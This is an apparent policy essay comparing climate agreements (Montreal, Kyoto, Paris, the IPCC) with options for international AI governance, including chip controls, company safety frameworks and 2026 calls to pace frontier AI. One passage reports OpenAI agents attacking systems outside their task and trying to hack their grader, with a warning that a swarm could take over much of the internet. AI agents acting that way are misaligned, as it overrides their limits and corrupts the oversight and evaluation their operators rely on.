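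China and India did not join at first. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to pay poorer members' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion, a modest sum for a global industrial change.

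The members also kept tightening the rules. In 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to the start of 1996. In 2007 they sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

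Every UN member has ratified the protocol. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, although scientists later detected illicit emissions of CFC-11. A UN-backed assessment published in January 2023 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Because CFCs also trap heat, the treaty has done more for the climate than Kyoto. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) cites a calculation that it had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

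### What made Montreal work

The Montreal Protocol had favourable economics, a threat of trade restrictions, money for poorer countries, cooperative manufacturers and the alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. These were all present at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the treaty's success.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what countries would have made in their own interest without the treaty. This explanation fits the American figures but works less well for China and India, which had planned to use more CFCs. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually good, but he thinks the treaty's design made a huge difference and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

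Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade ban. When he wrote, members had never needed to impose it, because the threat was enough. They also had a reason to carry out the threat, since the ban stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. But evidence that an unused threat worked is bound to be indirect. China and India joined after the rich countries agreed to pay, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough for them.

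People also disagree about DuPont. Some say it supported the treaty because it expected to lead the market for substitutes. Others say the substitutes were not ready in 1987 and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. Both may be true, since DuPont had the skills to make replacements but no customers until governments restricted the old product. The order of events favours the second account. If the treaty did prompt companies to develop substitutes, governments need not wait for a finished substitute before they agree on limits for AI.

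The Kyoto Protocol lacked such incentives. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract members, make them comply, and require large cuts. Kyoto required cuts of about 5% on average, and only from industrialised countries. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. This penalty was in effect self-imposed, because the country could demand a generous limit for that period as a condition of staying in.

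Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on steel. The European Union threatened tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state the president needed in the next election, and the United States withdrew its tariffs before the European ones began. The European Union, as the injured party, could impose the penalty and had a reason to do so.

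### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade in this way for carbon. Members of his *climate club* would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, so officials would not have to work out how much carbon went into each product. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club cut emissions much more than countries would alone. With a tariff, the result depended on how high a carbon price the club required.

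| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | Every region joins |
| $50 | 5% or more | The club achieves over 90% of the possible benefit |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Little more than without a club |

The club fails at $100 because doubling the carbon price more than doubles what a member spends on cutting emissions, while the tariff it avoids stays the same. Small penalties are enough when the sacrifices are also small. *Earth stewardship*, however, suggests that a club could reach full membership in the long run as taking part becomes a social norm.

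Barrett had already raised several objections to blunt trade penalties. They have to be severe to work, but severe penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, which makes the threat less credible. A penalized country that regards the treaty as unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. The penalty must apply to members that break their promises as well as to outsiders, or countries will join just to avoid it. But members who fear the penalty may weaken the treaty's targets. Nordhaus's club also needs changes to trade law, and the result could be very different if outsiders answered with tariffs. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) allows for such responses by simulating a world economy in which regions negotiate, set tariffs and can learn to punish those that break agreements.

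The nearest real case is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price, so it is much milder than Nordhaus's tariff on all goods. It still gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then keep the revenue. But it affects only what a country sells to Europe, and China, India and Russia have objected even to this limited charge.

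Barrett prefers separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, each using whatever enforcement suits it. A single treaty covering everything is only as strong as the part that is hardest to enforce. Negotiators on AI could likewise start with an activity they can control, such as very large training runs, instead of trying to govern all uses of AI at once.

### Chips as a trade penalty

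International agreements on AI have attracted few members so far. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, all wealthy, belonged to all seven main initiatives, while a hundred or more belonged to none. A trade penalty on non-members might persuade more countries to join, and advanced chips are the obvious goods to apply it to.

The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than that of CFCs ever was. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The first Trump administration kept the most advanced of these machines out of China. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, credits that step with pioneering this kind of control. Chinese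 chipmakers have struggled to replace the equipment they cannot buy. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, thinks they are probably stuck at an older generation of manufacturing. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage in computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

The closest thing to a chip club was a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days to sort countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and rivals got none. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, urged the Trump administration to keep some form of tiers and to use chips as leverage.

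Countries could escape Montreal's trade ban by joining the treaty, so the ban gave them a reason to join. The chip controls, even with tiers, give China no similar reason to change its conduct, because no promise it made about AI safety would end them. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and Sullivan told The Wire China (2025) that they "should not be up for negotiation".

The second Trump administration has been willing to bargain, but over trade. In late 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, seemingly for nothing in return, according to a December 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment. Rules issued the following month would allow Chinese customers up to half as many H200s as American customers buy, which could mean two million chips. In November 2026 the government tightened controls, restricting foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing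 power to Chinese companies and requiring licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil (GZERO Media, *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*).

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose tying the pressure to an agreement on AI itself. They argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing (deliberately slowing frontier AI) that would leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a deal that binds both sides. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, presents this as an exchange. If the United States eased the pressure once China agreed to slow down too, China would have a way to end the penalty, which today's controls do not give it.

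Rewarding China with more chips for joining creates a problem that the ozone treaty did not have. Regaining access to foreign markets did not make a refrigerator company better able to cheat, but more chips could help China catch up faster if it later broke the agreement. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. In the model, deterring a follower with that much computing power also takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Rewards that add less to China's AI capability, such as lower tariffs on other goods, would avoid this problem.

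China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the bargain. In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that American policy was still undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls. The firm thought a mixture was more likely than either one alone. A mixture may make sense domestically, but it leaves Beijing unsure what it would have to do to get the controls eased.

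### Access to models and markets

Access to the best American models could also be used to win and keep treaty members. Chinese developers train on these models' outputs, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and read what those companies' researchers publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could do none of this.

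This makes AI unlike carbon in a way that favours cooperation. In the emissions example, each outsider received 4 from other countries' restraint and gave up nothing. A country that relies on the leader's discoveries makes slower progress when the leader slows down, so it cannot benefit fully from the leader's restraint. In Gan's scenario, which is illustrative rather than measured, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. The effect fades as the follower catches up.

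Cutting off access to models is a weak penalty, however. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American AI companies already refuse to serve users in China, who get around this through foreign intermediaries. Bans also hurt the country that imposes them. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, so a threat to ban the models from the American market would meet opposition at home.

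### A fee instead of a penalty

Kapelko proposes a scheme for AI companies that needs no coercion. A matchmaker would arrange deals in which companies share computing power, data and some research. Because these deals would speed up AI development, the matchmaker would charge a fee (a Pigouvian tax) equal to the extra expected damage and spend the money on safety research. Companies would take part because the matchmaker would find partners and draw up contracts for them, and because it could exclude any that made deals without it. As safety research accumulated, there would eventually be no conditions under which companies race even though each expects to lose by racing.

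The scheme depends on the research improving safety without also advancing capabilities. Kapelko shows that if too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, expanding the scheme does not make it work.

The size of the fee is at least as serious a problem. Kapelko expects the gains from a deal to exceed any reasonable fee comfortably, but his formulas make the fee proportional to the damage D from a catastrophe. For two companies each worth V, the deal is worth more than the fee only if:

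D < μV / (λ(1 − π))

Here μ is the rate at which the companies' value grows, λ is the rate at which safety research progresses, and π is the probability that the technology is safe. If μ and λ are equal and π is 85%, no company will pay the full fee once a catastrophe would cost more than 6.7 times what the company is worth. A global catastrophe would cost far more than that. The tax would then prevent the deals, as intended, but the fund would stay empty and the companies would keep racing separately. If the matchmaker lowered the fee to attract customers, each deal could do more expected harm than the fee covered.

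### Is AI more like ozone or carbon?

The structure of the frontier AI industry is more like that of the industry behind ozone depletion than like the sources of climate change. A few companies lead the field, most of them in two countries, and they depend on a handful of suppliers, while carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and furnaces. An agreement on AI would need far fewer members than a climate treaty to make a difference, at least at first.

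Having few members also has the disadvantage of making trade bans less effective. The Montreal Protocol's ban grew stronger with each new member, because the market open to outsiders shrank. If the only essential members are the United States and China, there is no large group to join, and a ban amounts to one country refusing to trade with the other, at a cost to both. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could strengthen a ban through their role in the chip supply chain, but most of them depend on American protection, and China might not see them as neutral enforcers.

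It is also less clear that a country would benefit from acting alone on AI. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. A government that slows its AI companies reduces the risk they create, but it may lose ground to a rival that carries on. The ChinaTalk author thinks this loss would be smaller than most people assume, because China would have less to copy, and that the United States therefore may not need an agreement to regulate. If that is right, AI is more like ozone than it seems. But this reasoning assumes that China would remain a follower.

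The biggest gap in the comparison is that AI has no safe substitute that works as well as what it replaces. A refrigerator with a replacement chemical still keeps food cold, and the owner hardly notices the difference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes rules that would give companies an incentive to agree on AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company that switched alone would need ten times the computing power to get the same result, and no company could sustain that while its rivals used the more efficient method.

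DuPont's history suggests that a binding rule could change this. Its substitutes also cost more than CFCs, and became profitable only when governments restricted CFCs. If every frontier developer had to use safer methods, the companies best at them would gain, and might lobby for strict enforcement. But chemists in 1987 could test whether a compound contained chlorine, and had a reasonable idea of what would replace CFCs. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a very capable AI system is safe, so regulators would struggle to decide which methods qualify.

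The companies would also have to accept the rule. Chesterman points out that a few private firms decide what frontier AI to build and how fast, while governments control markets, infrastructure and important supplies. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no business other than frontier AI.

### When penalties harden rivalry

Barrett warned that a country hit with a trade penalty may respond with one of its own. China did this in 2025, when President Trump raised tariffs and it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. GZERO reports that the retaliation worked and Trump backed down. But McGuire thinks the United States could out-escalate China in a trade war. American officials have still acted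 as though the danger is real. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington's main challenge is to hold China back without provoking new limits on rare earths.

Penalties can also reduce the dependence that makes them work. According to the same report, China has avoided buying H200s in order to develop its own industry. The more chips it makes itself, the less it would lose by staying outside an agreement. China planned a domestic supply chain long before the export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment article, but the risk that a rival could cut it off gives it more reason to hurry. A threat to withhold chips is therefore probably more effective now than it will be in ten years.

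The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. If Chinese leaders think Americans believe this, they may see an offer to slow down together as a trick to keep China behind.

But pressure has not ended the talks. The November 2026 rule came out hours before Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, left for China, where he was due to discuss testing standards and an emergency line for AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent had pushed for the rule for months as a sign of resolve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The meetings went ahead, though earlier rounds had produced few tangible results.

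The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September round that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Self-enforcing treaties rely on the same logic, which also gives some guidance on penalties. A penalty is more likely to bring China into an agreement if China helps write the rule, the same rule applies to the United States, and both countries know in advance what would end the penalty, but the chip controls meet none of these conditions.

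## Voluntary pledges with regular review

Most climate diplomacy now relies on promises instead of penalties. Under *pledge and review*, each country sets its own target, reports on its progress, and faces regular pressure to aim higher. AI companies have made similar promises since 2024.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on rich countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries, so no president asked it to ratify Kyoto. The countries that stayed in met their limits, some by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. But Russia and much of eastern Europe found this easy because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Emissions grew fastest in countries without limits, above all China.

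Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover every large emitter. China and India refused binding limits, and the United States would not accept them without China. In the final hours, the leaders of those three countries, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord that let each country set its own target. The conference decides by consensus and a few governments objected, so it "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Even so, countries responsible for most of the world's emissions submitted pledges over the following months.

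The Paris Agreement of 2015 made this improvised arrangement permanent. It legally requires each country to submit a pledge, but not to achieve it. That let President Obama join without asking the Senate. It also made leaving easy, and President Trump has withdrawn the United States twice.

The Paris system works in a five-year cycle:

1. Each country submits a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution. It chooses the size of the cut, the base year and the gases covered, but each pledge is supposed to go further than the last.
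2. Every two years, it reports on its emissions and progress. Outside experts review the report, and a committee can discuss problems with the government but can't punish it.
3. Every five years, governments hold a global stocktake, which compares the world's total progress with the temperature goal. It does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels.
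4. Countries use the result to prepare their next pledges. The next stocktake is due in 2028, though the timing of the scientific report meant to inform it is uncertain, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

The pledges that followed the Dubai stocktake were due in 2025. By October 2026 only around two-thirds of countries had submitted one, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

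### How far the pledges fall short

UNEP now considers a significant overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. On the best path it still thinks possible, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the emissions cuts this would require with those countries have pledged.

| Cut in emissions from the 2025 level | Pledged | Needed for the best remaining path |
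|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5–8% | 18% |
| By 2035 | 11–15% | 45% |

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), warming would be 2.6°C if every country kept its pledge and then continued with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if countries also met their long-term net-zero targets.

The outlook is worse than a year earlier, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Also in January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States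 remains a party until at least January 2027.

COP31, the annual UN climate conference, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. The draft "Antalya pact" acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5°C of warming but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it for that reason, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out and say many developing countries would have accepted the text. A small group of countries had blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a larger group would not sign without one. Decisions required consensus, so neither group could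 prevail. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes growing calls to reform that rule.

More than a decade after the Paris Agreement, countries still disagree about what a national pledge should contain. Governments at the conference failed to agree on guidance about the features of pledges, and Chatterjee and Kung report that the question moves automatically to the next session. The conference settled 36 other agenda items, according to its presidency.

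### Did the pledges change anything?

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected existing policies to produce 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100, but it now expects 2.8°C. According to Carbon Brief, emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

Supporters of pledge and review credit it with part of this improvement. When nearly every government promises to cut emissions, manufacturers can expect a large market for solar panels and batteries. They build bigger factories, costs fall, and governments can then afford to promise more. On this view, the pledges don't need to be binding, because they work by changing what investors expect.

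Sceptics answer that the pledges mostly recorded what countries would have done anyway. India promised in 2015 that 40% of its generating capacity would be free of fossil fuels by 2030, and reached that level in 2021. Russia's pledge allowed its emissions to rise. Even now, keeping all the pledges would reduce warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, which suggests that most governments promise little more than they already plan to do.

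That last figure doesn't settle the question, since some of today's policies may exist because of earlier pledges. But the timing supports the sceptics on technology, because German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar panels much cheaper before the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, and China had commercial reasons to continue. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted those policies without Paris.

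Barrett and Dannenberg tested the review process in another of their laboratory games. Players who reviewed one another's pledges set higher targets and promised more, but review made little difference to what they contributed. The game tested only the effect of peer pressure, because it included no technology that could become cheaper. The Paris Agreement probably did more by changing expectations than by applying peer pressure, though how much more is unknown.

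### Agreements sector by sector

In *Five Times Faster* (2023), Simon Sharpe, a former British climate official, argues that governments have been wrong to negotiate over targets for whole economies. He considers such targets too remote from the decisions that cut emissions, which governments and companies make separately for power, cars, steel and other sectors. He proposes that the countries that dominate each sector agree on specific actions.

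China, the European Union and the United States account for more than half of world car sales. If they set similar dates for ending the sale of petrol cars, manufacturers would shift investment to electric cars sooner, and electric cars would become cheaper everywhere. A cleaner steel producer can lose orders to its rivals, so the main steel-producing countries would need to apply similar standards at the same time.

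More than 40 countries endorsed goals for separate sectors at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed up to a global target in Antalya, while the main talks were failing, of getting 35% of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035. Smaller groups can evidently agree when almost 200 governments cannot. But these goals are voluntary, and a global percentage does not specify what any one country should do.

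Sharpe's argument about steel applies to AI because a common rule would stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones. His argument about cars applies only if cooperation would also make safe AI cheaper, which Newman doubts.

### Company safety commitments

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to the Paris Agreement began in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below it.

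As countries do under the Paris Agreement, the companies chose the content themselves. By the end of 2025 about a dozen had published a framework, though xAI missed its own deadline for a final version. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes part of the Seoul promise binding on them. The law still lets each company set its own thresholds.

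Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracked, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, shortly before releasing a new model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

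The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. It replaced that promise with one to delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that stopping while rivals continued would not make the world safer. Gan's model of the race supports that argument.

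A company can have good reason to revise a threshold. The early frameworks set thresholds for capabilities that nobody had yet seen, so some were bound to be wrong. But when the company that set a threshold also decides when to change it, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse to weaken its commitment.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

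Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was slight, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

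Amodei thought that proposals to pause AI in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show how training can go wrong, so an extra year or two of research would now be valuable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
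2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Three other rival chief executives also expressed support: Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

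President Trump rejected the idea within a day. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could ruin them. DuPont's 1986 support for limits on CFCs is a partial precedent, though the company had other products to sell.

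David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they already risked enormous liability for a damaging cyberattack. The last two points have some merit, but neither one company's restraint nor liability is enough to end a race.

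Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump said the proposal would help China, Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The European reply missed the point, since Amodei had not proposed a halt. The Chinese suspicion was easier to understand because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead and supported continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

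Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports, but neither leader promised to limit anything.

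On 10 November, before his trip to China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later it was still unclear whether the incident channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted. In Paris cycle terms, the two governments have begun to discuss reporting but have not yet made any pledges to report on.

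The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the steps into law.

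On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He still opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his main proposals:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
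- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Although Anthropic had weakened its formal promise to stop, the delay shows that a leading company can still exercise some restraint on its own. Six weeks is short, however, compared with the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

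Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they did too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. The new Congress may be more willing to act, since Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. But Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that Trump can veto any bill, and that overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

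AI policy may therefore move from voluntary commitments to binding rules, the opposite of climate policy. Climate negotiators gave up binding targets because no authority could impose them on unwilling states. Governments can impose rules on AI companies, so voluntary commitments could be a first step towards national law, even if rival countries still agree only to voluntary commitments with each other.

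### What makes review effective

Review needs a common measure, and even in climate policy governments can manipulate the figures. In 2020 Brazil kept its percentage target but raised its estimate of past emissions, which allowed it to emit more. Comparisons can also mislead without manipulation. UNEP's latest report puts the gap in 2035 between the pledges and the best remaining 1.5°C path at 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the path in the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The difference comes from replacing a path that had become impossible, not from progress. The gap between pledges and current policies also narrowed, but largely because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations.

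AI pledges have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and each company chooses its own tests. Regulators could have the same evaluator run the same tests on every company's models, though companies might then train their models to pass. Waiting periods are easier to compare, because a 60-day delay is the same at every company, but they don't show whether a company used the time well.

Outside evaluators could make reviews of AI companies more thorough than those under the Paris Agreement, where experts mainly examine governments' reports on themselves. Embedded evaluators could see how a company trains its models and whether staff follow the rules. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, but an evaluator invited by a company may lose access after an unwelcome report. Under the White House accord,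 the outside auditors report to the company's board. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator appointed them and the company could not dismiss them.

Reviews must also come often enough to affect decisions. A five-year cycle suits power stations that run for decades, but Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm covered only the next six to twelve months. AI reviews should therefore happen whenever a company plans to train or use a much more capable model, rather than on fixed dates.

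Finally, pledges need a consequence for falling short. A country that misses its Paris target faces criticism, and it can leave the agreement if it dislikes that. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can avoid the fine by weakening the framework first, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. Amodei proposes a power to block unsafe models, which would be much harder to avoid. No authority could use such a power against both the United States and China, so if one of them broke a pledge to the other, the most likely consequence would be that the other resumed the work it had postponed.

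## Scientific panels and the talks they inform

Reviewing a pledge is easier when governments already agree on the facts. In climate policy, they get those facts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. AI now has two rough counterparts, the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments ask scientists to assess what others have published, and hundreds of them do so unpaid. Each cycle produces three main reports, on climate science, on the effects of warming, and on ways to cut emissions. All three go through the same stages:

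1. Governments elect a group of scientists to lead the work and approve an outline.
2. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the leading scientists choose among them.
3. The authors assess published research and write a first draft, which any interested expert can register to review.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft, along with a first version of a short summary for policymakers. The authors' replies to all the comments are public.
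5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. They only "accept" the full report, which according to the IPCC (2024) means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating its wording.

The fifth assessment, completed in 2014, took six years. It had more than 830 lead authors and editors, and about 2,000 expert reviewers sent in over 140,000 comments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*.

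Authors also state how sure they are in standard terms, which the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* calls calibrated language. "High confidence" reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, while "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

### What approval gains and costs

Governments approve the summary line by line, which commits them to a shared set of facts. Delegates can ask for different wording, but the authors can refuse anything that contradicts the full report. In 2021 the delegates, including those from Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, approved the statement that people have unequivocally warmed the climate. Their negotiators can still argue about who should pay, but they can't easily dismiss the science as another country's propaganda.

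Governments also use these sessions, which often run through the night, to influence the message. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, describes the session as their last chance to do so. In 2014 they removed figures comparing emissions by countries' income level from one summary, though the figures stayed in the full report.

A panel's wording can be cautious even when governments don't interfere. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out one of the main reasons to worry, that the ice sheets might start flowing into the sea faster, because published research could not yet support a figure for it.

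The consensus rule also lets a few governments hold up the timetable. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the report on climate science, told Reuters that agreeing on publication dates used to take minutes (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). Governments have now failed to agree on dates for the seventh assessment at six in-person meetings in a row. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake under the Paris Agreement. India, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya want more time, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

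The countries asking for more time point out that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to fit unpaid IPCC work around their jobs. Critics suspect oil producers of stalling. Both explanations may be right, since the countries asking include Kenya, which has little oil to protect, as well as Saudi Arabia, which has a lot.

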